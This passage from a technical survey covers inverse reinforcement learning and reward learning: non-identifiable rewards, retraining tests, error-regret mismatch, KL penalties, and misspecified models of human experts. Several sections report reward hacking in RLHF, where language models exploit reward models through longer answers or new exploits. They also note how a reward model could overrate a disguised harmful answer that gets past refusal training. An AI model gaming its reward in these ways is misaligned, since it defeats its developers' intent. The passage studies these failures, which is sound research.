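In a second paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the same two researchers argue that worst-case choices can be too cautious and prefer an average over the remaining rewards. The average needs weights, and the obvious ones are not neutral. Treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely makes some expert policies more probable than others before anyone has seen the expert. Lazzati and Metelli choose weights that treat all policies alike, and the average reward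 then has a simple formula. For an expert with a bonus for randomness, up to scale and an added constant, it is

r(s, a) = log π(a | s).

This is the reward we get by setting every V(s) to zero in the family of fitting rewards from the start of the report. An agent that plans with it in a new environment tries to repeat the expert's actions wherever it can. In the café example, this reward assigns the expert's whole preference to the walk and none to the café. That is correct if the expert has the original reward, but if the expert has the shaped one, the agent would still choose a after the swap and lose 19. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods implicitly make the same choice by treating the expert as if it cared only about immediate reward.

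A user who knows where the learned reward will be used can at least reduce the statistical error. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) consider a source environment with expert demonstrations and a target environment with recorded data but no expert. They first remove the ambiguity in the reward by assumption, for example by fixing the reward for giving a patient no treatment. The usual method then estimates the reward from the source and plans with it in the target, so any error in the estimate carries over into the plan. Their method solves both problems together, which to a first approximation cancels the error from imperfect fitting in the source.

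In a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, the coupled method cut the mean squared error in the target's action values from 5.41 to 3.17 with 2,500 source episodes. The regret of the resulting policy barely changed, falling from 0.171 to 0.168. Both methods relied on the same assumption about untreated patients. If that assumption is wrong, the coupled method only estimates the wrong reward more precisely.

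## Testing a learned reward by training a new policy on it

A learner that outputs a reward usually trains a policy alongside it, but that policy's good behaviour does not show that the reward is right. To test the reward by itself, a researcher freezes it, discards the first policy, trains a new one from scratch on the frozen reward alone, and scores the new policy by the intended reward. Scoring requires knowing the intended reward, so researchers run most of these tests in simulations where they wrote that reward themselves. Elsewhere, a person has to judge how the new policy behaves.

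The second policy can fail where the first succeeded because people correct the reward while the first is training. In a common method, a person repeatedly compares pairs of short clips of the policy's behaviour, the learner refits its reward to the comparisons, and the policy trains on the new reward. If the policy adopts a bad behaviour that the reward overrates, the behaviour appears in the next clips and the person ranks it lower. The reward therefore becomes accurate for the behaviour that the first policy tried during training. The second policy starts from a different point and may try different behaviour, and if the reward overrates some of it, nobody corrects the mistake.

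### Relearning failures

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call the first policy the sampler and the second the relearner. They generated their comparisons from a known true reward using the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model applied to a choice between two clips. They set β = 1 and used each clip's total reward as its value.

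McKinney and colleagues ran their first test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Each run of reward learning used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. They varied how long the sampler trained between batches of comparisons, so that its total training ranged from one million to eight million steps. Each setting had ten runs, with five relearners per run. Samplers that trained longer performed better, but the relearners trained on the resulting rewards performed worse.

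With eight million steps, most of the clips showed good running, while with one million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfitted to good running and so guided a new policy poorly, since a new policy starts out moving at random. This is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for instance by adding clips of bad running to the eight-million-step data.

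The second test used a board of 400 squares, divided into an inside and an outside half by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying inside, and the samplers mostly did, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside. With a single neural network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The networks had assigned spuriously high rewards to some outside squares, and the relearners went there. Averaging five networks lowered these rewards, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging barely affected the samplers, so evaluating them alone would not have revealed the improvement.

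The two tests seem to show different problems. On the board, McKinney and colleagues computed the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so the reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour. In HalfCheetah, the learned reward might still have favoured good running but been hard to learn from. A failed retraining therefore shows that the reward is a poor training signal for that algorithm, though the reward's optimal policy may still be good.

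A successful retraining doesn't identify the reward either. On a smaller board of 100 squares, training the sampler for more than 400,000 steps moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by a distance that ignores potential shaping and scale, but the relearners did not get noticeably worse. The shaped reward in the café example would pass a retraining test perfectly under the original dynamics but fail once the destinations were swapped. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes learned rewards that matched the true reward on an expert's transitions but differed from it elsewhere. The distorted reward still produced a good policy in one altered environment, but in another it would have sent the agent to an object that destroyed the goal, giving a true return of zero.

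The result can also depend on how long the new policy trains. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applied the test to rewards corrected with human feedback. New policies were near-optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic, but performance in the glucose simulation deteriorated when training ran much longer than it had during reward learning. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* also found that, in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect reward often improves true performance up to a critical point and then reduces it. Reports of successful retraining should therefore state how long the new policy trained.

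### How a small error permits a large regret

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, studied the problem mathematically. A reward model has an error-regret mismatch if its average error on the data is low but the policy trained on it has high regret. They measure the error as the average gap between the learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward. Their normalised regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst possible one, whereas an nEVD of 1 corresponds to a random policy. A data distribution is safe for limits ε and L if every optimal policy for every reward model with an error of at most ε has regret below L.

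Suppose that every journey in the route example starts at A and that there is a third route, along a cliff, with a true reward of −12. The detour makes up 50% of the data, the mud 49.9% and the cliff 0.1%. The learned reward is exactly right for the detour (−2) and the mud (−4), but it gives the cliff −1. The true rewards span a range of 10, so the average error is

0.001 × 11/10 = 0.0011.

A test on pairs of different routes drawn from the same data would show that the learned reward ranks about 99.6% of them correctly, but the reward's optimal policy takes the cliff on every journey and has a regret of 1. The agent meets the lava at B on only 5% of journeys whatever it does, which limits how much a mistake there can matter. The cliff's rarity in the data sets no such limit, because how often the agent takes the cliff depends on its policy.

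Fluri and colleagues prove that a low enough error rules this out, provided that every action in every state has some chance of appearing in the data. As Lukas Fluri states the result in a summary of the paper, the data are safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of returns / range of rewards) × D_min × L,

where D_min is the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the data. If the agent faces the same three routes again and again, the discount and the two ranges cancel, which leaves D_min × L/√2. For L = 1, the limit is about 0.0007. The exact limit in this example is 0.001, because the learned reward must overrate the cliff by 10 before the cliff looks as good as the detour. If the cliff made up one millionth of the data, the exact limit would be one millionth too. In a realistic environment with a huge number of states and actions, some pairs must be extremely rare, so the required error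 may be too small to reach in practice.

The negative result fixes the error limit ε first. The data are unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and all the state-action pairs it uses make up less than ε of the data, because a reward model can overrate exactly those pairs without exceeding the limit. Collecting more data on one bad policy doesn't always help. If ε = 0.01 and 100 bad policies share no state-action pairs, the pairs used by at least one of them must make up 1% of the data or less. Fluri and colleagues prove that no data distribution is safe in such a case.

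These results concern the worst case. The data count as unsafe if even one reward model within the error limit is bad, however unlikely training is to produce it. The false peaks on the 400-square board show that neural networks sometimes make this kind of error, but the theorems give no estimate of how often.

### What a penalty for straying changes

Language-model developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, which is the model before this stage of training. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight λ, the best policy for a single choice is

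π(a) ∝ π_ref(a) × exp(R̂(a)/λ),

where R̂ is the learned reward. The table uses λ = 1 and a reference policy that takes each route as often as it appears in the data.

| Learned reward for the cliff | Average error | Cliff journeys without a penalty | Cliff journeys with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −12 (correct) | 0 | 0% | almost 0% |
| −1 | 0.0011 | 100% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.0018 | 100% | 84% |

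In the second row, the penalty works well. The policy's regret is 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the reference policy. In the third row, the regret is 0.84, so training has made the policy far worse.

With the penalty, the learned reward must overrate the cliff route by more before the policy takes it, but the extra amount grows only with the logarithm of the route's rarity. At λ = 1, if the route is ten times rarer, its learned reward needs to be only 2.3 higher to have the same effect, and each unit of overrating adds only a tenth as much to the average error. A penalty therefore protects against moderate mistakes but not against large ones on very rare behaviour.

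Fluri and colleagues' theorems follow the same pattern. If the data cover everything and the error is small enough, the penalised policy has lower regret than the reference policy, unless the reference policy is already the best under the penalised true reward. But for any fixed error and penalty, data are unsafe if they contain too little of what a worst-case policy would do. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for data generated by the reference policy itself, which is the usual case for language models. Lukas Fluri's example is a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space would almost never appear in the data, so the reward model could overrate it with almost no increase in its error.

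### Reward models trained on human preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model trains on the reward model's scores. Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. A retraining test uses the reward model to train a language model it has never been paired with.

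Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, compared the accuracy of reward models with their performance in two uses. In most of the benchmark, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers from a fixed language model. They then used 17 of the reward models to train a language model. The starting language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a simpler training method with the same preference data reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about the same result as the simpler method, as long as they suited the language model.

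Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. Performance fell when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model or was trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training. Choosing among 16 answers keeps the language model close to what it already produces, but training can move it to answers on which nobody has checked the reward model.

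Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *R-Align*. They took two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. On three benchmarks, the first was 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% accurate, and the second was 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% accurate. They then used each one to train the same language model under the same settings. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The language model kept improving in the first run, but its performance collapsed in the second.

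The second reward model had more often chosen the right answer for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it used bullet points. On one benchmark, 59% of its correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 40% for the first. Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues tried, accuracy correlated with the language model's later performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that also required sound reasons correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. This result is promising, but it covers only a few reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give better reasons.

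Accuracy also counts all of a reward model's mistakes equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some wrong rankings are harmless or even helpful in training, and weights them by the harm they do. The weighted score usually predicted performance after training better than accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained on a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

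Finding and correcting the exploits may not be enough. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried this in a clinical setting, supplementing a reward model's original 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 that showed how a language model had exploited it. The new reward model had similar test accuracy. When the researchers trained a language model on it, the scores on a separate evaluation again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the exploits were new.

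These studies show that reward models can predict preferences and that some reward models can train a language model successfully, but none of the studies shows that a reward is unique. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the predicted preferences for that prompt.

### Recovering the reward behind a fine-tuned model

IRL can also be used to infer the reward that shaped a language model during RLHF. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), *The Alignment Auditor* and *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tried this with known training rewards, so that the result could be checked. All three rely on contrasting answers from after RLHF with answers from before it.

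The goal is to recover the reward used in training, which may differ from what people wanted. If RLHF mistakenly rewarded long answers, an accurate reconstruction should reward them too.

| | Does the reward predict preferences? | Does it retrain a model? | Is it unique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | sorts 84% to 89% of sentences correctly as toxic or non-toxic | yes for the smaller model, unclear for the larger | no |
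| *The Alignment Auditor* | picks the answer from after RLHF in 73% to 77% of pairs | yes, but not after the first round of data | not shown |
| Beigi and colleagues | agrees with the training reward on 84% to 88% of pairs | yes | not claimed |

The percentages measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the methods. Joselowitz and colleagues' recovered rewards classified sentences slightly more accurately than the training reward did, which suggests they were not exact copies of it.

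Joselowitz and colleagues retrained two small models with the recovered reward. In the smaller model, RLHF with the original reward had cut the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, and the recovered reward cut it to 6.2%. In the larger model, the original reward had cut it only from 23.7% to 22.2%, and the recovered reward cut it to 22.3%. The larger model's two results are close, but the original effect was so small that a much worse reward might have produced a similar result.

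Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward model after each of 60 rounds of training and found evidence that the learned reward is not unique. Eight of the 60 saved models performed similarly well but scored the sentences differently. Some gave toxic sentences large penalties, and others gave non-toxic sentences large rewards. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as useful because a practitioner can choose the reward that suits the task. That may be reasonable for someone building a new model, but an auditor who wants to know which reward shaped an existing model still has several candidates.

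*The Alignment Auditor* gives an example of a learned reward that predicts well but fails when used to train a new policy. It updates a posterior over rewards in five rounds of data and uses the posterior mean as the reward for training a language model. With the reward from the first round, the language model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from the second round on, its answers were fluent and toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. In a separate comparison, inference in one round and in five rounds had nearly the same pairwise accuracy (76.0% and 75.2%), so accuracy would have been a poor guide to which reward to use.

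The posterior also became much narrower, which the paper presents as a reduction in non-identifiability. But this posterior covers only linear rewards on fixed features, and the method approximates it by treating the weights as independent. If two features always rise and fall together in the data, the comparisons constrain only the sum of their weights, and the exact posterior stays as wide as the prior along the difference between the weights. The variance of each weight would still shrink in the approximation, so the approximate posterior can narrow even where the data have not reduced the ambiguity.

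Beigi and colleagues ran the most explicit retraining test. They recovered rewards from models trained on five different reward models, then trained the original baseline on each recovered reward with the same settings. GPT-4 preferred the retrained model's answers to the original RLHF model's in 46% to 49% of comparisons (50% would mean no preference). In a comparison of methods, the retrained model scored 4.41 under the training reward, compared with 4.55 for the original RLHF model and 2.15 for the baseline. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the same pairs without fitting a separate reward model, scored 4.52. Because a model can closely copy the behaviour without an explicit reward, a close copy is weaker evidence that the recovered reward is the right one.

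Beigi and colleagues say that they do not need to recover the exact training reward, only one that explains the change in behaviour. Solving the formula for the penalised policy shows what even perfect knowledge of both models would leave open:

R(x, y) = λ log[π_E(y | x) / π_0(y | x)] + c(x),

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π_E the model after RLHF and π_0 the model before it. The term c(x) can be any number for each prompt, and if λ is unknown, so is the scale of the reward. With finite samples there is further ambiguity about answers that neither model produces. *Learning from Failures* (2025) tries to narrow the possibilities by giving extra weight to pairs that the recovered reward misjudges or finds hard to separate. This can rule out some wrong rewards, but only where such pairs exist.

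Retraining from the same baseline is also easier than the tests on HalfCheetah, where the new policies started from random initializations. The data already include the baseline's answers, so the recovered reward reflects some information about where the new policy starts as well as where the old one ended. Malik and colleagues' results suggest that training a language model from a different family on the recovered reward would be a harder test.

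## Checking the model of the expert before speaking of intention

Retraining a policy on a recovered reward can succeed even when the reward misrepresents what the expert wants. To infer a reward from behaviour, a learner needs a model of how the expert's wants lead to their actions, and every check so far has assumed that this model is correct. If it is wrong, further demonstrations can make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

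### An expert with a habit

Suppose the mud penalty in the route example is small, with m = 1 and l = 10, but the expert takes the detour from A every time. Perhaps the mud was deep last winter and the expert never went back to the direct route. The detour has a penalty of 2 and the direct route a penalty of 1, so the habit loses 1 on each journey from A.

The learner has no information about the habit. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, each detour multiplies the odds of m = 4 against m = 1 by about 3.3, regardless of why the expert took it.

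| Detours seen from A | Probability of m = 4 | 95% bound on nEVD | True nEVD of the MAP policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.27 | 2.00 |

A learner using the regret rule with ε = 0.3 stops after the third detour, and one with a patience of five stops after the sixth. Both end up with a policy twice as bad as a random one.

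Demonstrations from B don't correct the error, because the expert crosses the mud there, which is the better choice whether m is 1 or 4. The learner then infers that lava is heavily penalized and adopts the policy "detour from A, mud from B". This policy matches the expert everywhere, so it would pass any held-out test, but its true nEVD is 1.36, the same as the expert's.

The expert is more consistent than the model predicts. With m = 4 and β = 1, the expert should cross the mud from A about 12% of the time, so the probability of thirty detours in a row is only about 2%. Assuming a more careful expert, with β = 4, improves the fit. But each detour then multiplies the odds of m = 4 by about 56, which makes the learner even more confident in the wrong answer.

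An expert who wrongly believed the mud was still deep would behave the same way. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this as a second kind of ambiguity, in which behaviour only partly determines an agent's model of the world, just as it only partly determines the agent's reward.

### Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from planning

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states the problem in its most general form. It represents a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward and p is a "planner", a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

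Even if the learner already knows π and the environment perfectly, every reward is compatible with π. For any R, a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π turns R into π. The following five pairs of planner and reward all produce "detour from A, mud from B".

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action | −2 for the detour, −4 for mud, −10 for lava |
| Takes the best action, except for a habit at A | −2 for the detour, −1 for mud, −10 for lava |
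| Always follows this policy | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what this policy does, 0 otherwise |
| Takes the worst action | 2 for the detour, 4 for mud, 10 for lava |

In the earlier example, changing the environment distinguished a reward for the walk from a reward for the café, but only because the model of the expert stayed fixed. Here the planner is also unknown, and a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce whatever the expert does in the new environment.

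If a reward R and its negative −R are both still possible, any policy could have a regret of at least half the range between the highest and lowest possible returns under R. The policy's regret under R is the highest return minus its own, and its regret under −R is its own return under R minus the lowest. These two regrets add up to the whole range, so they can't both be less than half of it.

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any compatible pair contains enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. The last three rows of the table show how to build a pair from π or from another pair with very little extra code. Pairs like those in the third and fourth rows are therefore among the simplest. The last row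 reverses both the planner and the reward, so a reasonable account of someone's goals and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

The argument that simplicity favours the wrong answer also requires that the account people would endorse be clearly *more* complex than the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. They point out that a reasonable account has to include many details about biases, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree about what is rational, and that long efforts to find a simple theory of human rationality have failed.

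These points show that the reasonable account is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might do so using the person's real goals. Small differences between hypotheses that are "about equally simple" could also matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability, so ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less probable. However, the choice of programming language can decide which of two programs of similar length is shorter, and nothing guarantees that the shorter one describes the person correctly. The conjecture is open to doubt, but the basic result doesn't depend on it. A learner still needs some assumption about how people pursue their goals, and it can't get that assumption from the demonstrations.

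### Where the missing assumptions could come from

Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, argues that it is possible to know what other people want. People judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. On his account, they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what counts as a preference and what as a mistake, and a learner would need some of these too.

Psychology is one source of better behavioural models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) notes that IRL methods usually assume optimal behaviour plus noise, under the true dynamics, and instead estimates how limits on attention distort a person's choices. In the route example, a learner that allowed for habits at familiar junctions could treat m = 1 as a serious possibility. Its posterior would then depend heavily on how common it assumed such habits to be, and that assumption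 would have to come from studies of people rather than from more detours. Better models seem to help. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong behavioural model caused large errors in the inferred reward, and reducing the mismatch reduced the errors.

People also change, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for estimating a person's suboptimality assume a fixed policy. Someone new to the area might take the detour for a week, then try the mud and never take the detour again. A model with a fixed policy would average the two periods, even though the later choices are better evidence of what the person wants.

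The learner could also ask the expert. An answer such as "I don't mind the mud, I just always go that way" would seem to solve the problem at A, but the learner still has to interpret it, because speech is also behaviour. Armstrong describes an optimistic case in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences teach the learner roughly what the words mean, after which it can learn from psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about themselves. In his pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate, and the learner goes wrong as soon as it moves beyond those examples. He does not settle which case is right. Language models can clearly discuss human biases the way people do, which favours the optimistic case, but that is a lesser ability than correctly separating one person's habits from their wishes.

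In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. An expert who takes the detour out of habit might watch a robot cross the mud and approve. The disagreement would show that at least one response was biased. Deciding which to trust still requires an assumption, and a bias that affects both equally would go unnoticed.

Finally, one can look inside the decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand can beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her, or she may want Bob to win and call because his confidence suggests he has the better hand. These exactly opposite goals lead to the same action. If Alice were a program, one could read her code to see whether she calculated from the cards or from Bob's behaviour,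 provided the variables represent what their names suggest. Nobody can yet read a human brain that way.

### How wrong the model may be

No realistic model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so a user needs to know how much error is acceptable. For the standard models, and assuming unlimited data, Skalse and Abate work out which departures from the assumed model still leave the learner with a reward that has the right optimal policies, or one that ranks all policies correctly.

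| Assumed expert | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | none | none (the ranking is usually uncertain even if the model is right) |
| Boltzmann | any, if the expert tries every action and takes the best one most often in each state | a different β |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | no simple description | a different weight on the bonus |

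The condition for the Boltzmann model allows the expert to deviate somewhat from the model. Suppose m = 1 and the expert takes the detour from A 40% of the time, instead of the 27% that the model predicts. If m can take any value, the learner infers that m is about 1.6. This estimate is wrong, but it still makes the mud the better route. At 60%, the learner infers m = 2.4 and chooses the detour. But the condition applies to every state separately, so a single strong habit violates it even if the expert behaves perfectly everywhere else.

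Villin and colleagues find a similar division for experts who maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. If the expert is more or less random than the learner assumes, only the scale of the learned reward changes, within the size limit on the weights. An expert who is mistaken about the objective adds a bias to the regret that remains however many demonstrations the learner sees. A policy computed from the learned reward is therefore roughly as good as the expert's, apart from an error that shrinks with more demonstrations.

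The effects of errors about the environment are harder to limit. The café example shows this with a true reward of 1 for the walk and 0 for the café, and an expert whose discount is 0.9. A learner that assumes a discount of 0.95 could infer rewards of −94 for the walk and 100 for the café, which fit the expert's choices perfectly because −94 + 0.95 × 100 = 1. At the expert's real discount, the same journey is worth −94 + 0.9 × 100 = −4, so the learned reward favours staying away.

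Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen with any error in the transition rules, and with any error in the discount, however small, as long as actions affect where the agent goes. In both cases, no bound below 0.5 can be guaranteed for the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards, which runs from 0 to 1. The theorems cover all three models in the table and any others with the same basic ambiguities, but they describe the worst case. If the learner's discount were wrong by only 0.001, the café would need a reward of more than 1,000 to reverse the choice, and a prior against such extreme rewards would reduce the danger.

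Small errors in the expert's policy can matter too. If crossing the mud gives 0.001 less reward than the detour, a Boltzmann expert takes the detour 50.025% of the time, and if it gives 0.001 more, 49.975%. A change of 0.05 percentage points in the policy is therefore enough to reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate show that every continuous model of behaviour has this weakness, but their proof uses rewards very close to zero, where the expert is nearly indifferent and a mistake loses little reward in absolute terms.

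### Preferences that change as time passes

The standard models all assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay reduces a reward by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt) after t steps, describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2025) illustrate the difference with an example about a gym in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

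Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the results 30, while going home is worth 0. With k = 1, the full plan looks worthwhile from the start:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

The person's behavior depends on how they handle the reversal. A "resolute" person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A "naïve" person buys the membership and then goes home. A "sophisticated" person foresees that they would go home, so they never buy the membership.

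Suppose a learner watches the naïve person and assumes they are an optimal expert with exponential discounting. The person bought a membership and then went home without exercising, although they could have gone home directly. Under that model, buying the membership must have a reward of at least 0. The learner therefore concludes that this person doesn't mind paying for memberships and doesn't consider exercise worth the effort. This account is consistent with the behaviour, but anyone who has paid for an unused membership knows it's wrong.

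Using the correct discount function removes the mismatch, but the learner may still be unable to infer the best policy under a different discount function. Skalse and Abate prove this for noisy versions of all three types in environments where every journey ends within a fixed number of steps. In almost any such environment, even unlimited data on behaviour doesn't determine that policy if the two functions treat the first step of delay differently. A learner who hoped to help the gym member act on consistent, long-term preferences therefore couldn't work out from behaviour alone which actions would best satisfy them. These theorems assume that the learner knows the person's discount function, and the paper leaves the effect of using a wrong one to future work.

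### What tolerance of noise shows

In a small simulation, Trinh and colleagues tested their regret rule with imperfect teachers by varying the percentage of suboptimal demonstrations. The rule's decisions about when to stop remained more than 95% accurate until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of false positives, where the learner stops although its regret is too high, stayed below 5% until around 20% were suboptimal. The percentage of suboptimal demonstrations had no clear effect on how many demonstrations the learner requested.

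The people in the user study made fewer mistakes than that. On average, 14% of their demonstrations were suboptimal in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task. This is encouraging for teachers who sometimes make mistakes, but Trinh and colleagues varied how many demonstrations were wrong, and where the mistakes occur matters at least as much.

Two hypothetical experts with m = 1 each give 100 demonstrations, 14 from A and the rest from places without mud. Each makes 14 mistakes. The first expert's mistakes are scattered, so two fall at A, while the second expert makes all 14 at A out of habit.

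| | Detours from A | Mud crossings from A | Odds after 100 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered mistakes | 2 | 12 | about 260 million to 1 for m = 1 |
| A habit at A | 14 | 0 | about 16 million to 1 for m = 4 |

Correct choices at A outweigh the first expert's scattered mistakes, but the second expert makes no correct choices where the habit applies. An overall error rate of 14% is therefore reassuring only if the mistakes are spread out, and people's mistakes often aren't. Trinh and colleagues suggest a calibration stage that would estimate how suboptimal a teacher is and set β accordingly. That would help with the first expert, but for the second, a single β would describe the teacher's average reliability and would not capture the one place where the teacher is always wrong.

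### When the written reward is only evidence

The 8% in the driving task is also hard to interpret because participants wrote their own rewards, by giving weights to the three lanes, collisions and the dirt at the roadside. Trinh and colleagues interpret the figure as showing that people don't perfectly follow even rewards they have specified themselves. Some participants may instead have driven exactly as they meant to but chosen the wrong weights, so that correct demonstrations were judged against an incorrect reward.

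Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that a written reward should count as evidence of what its author wanted, not as the definition of it. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward contains no sensible value for it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava.

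Their method assumes that people tend to write rewards that work well where they expect to use them:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training).

There was no lava in training, so every possible penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour there, and the posterior over that penalty is the same as the prior. One of the paper's approximations makes the connection with demonstrations explicit. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert.

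In the route example, suppose the user writes −2 for lava after testing only journeys from A. That number provides no more evidence than another detour from A, so l = 10 keeps its probability of 0.2. Planning with the average reward would still send the agent across the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had their robot plan for the worst of the rewards sampled from its posterior, and it usually avoided lava when it could tell the types of terrain apart. The task became much harder for every method when the robot relied on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and target squares, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

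This caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method requires a specification of which rewards the author could have written, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit, and it assumes that the author's errors are unsystematic. An author who always forgets the same thing breaks this assumption and resembles the expert who always takes the detour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) offers a partial remedy, in which the author writes a separate reward for each of several environments and the robot combines them as observations of a single true reward. Writing a separate reward for journeys from B would at least make the user think about lava.

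A fitted reward best explains the evidence under the assumed model. Calling it the intended reward also claims that it captures what the person meant, which can't be true if the learner has no way to represent what the person cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. Trinh and colleagues likewise assume that the robot and the demonstrator share the same features.

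A good fit does not show that the features are complete. Suppose the expert's penalty for crossing mud is 1, but frogs breed in the mud near A, and disturbing them adds a penalty of 3. The expert takes the detour from A, which has a penalty of 2. At another place, where there are no frogs and the detour has a penalty of 3, the expert crosses the mud. A learner with a single feature for mud can explain both choices with m = 2.5, without any sign that a feature is missing. If the detour from A became longer and its penalty rose to 3, the expert would still take it, but the learner would go through the frogs.
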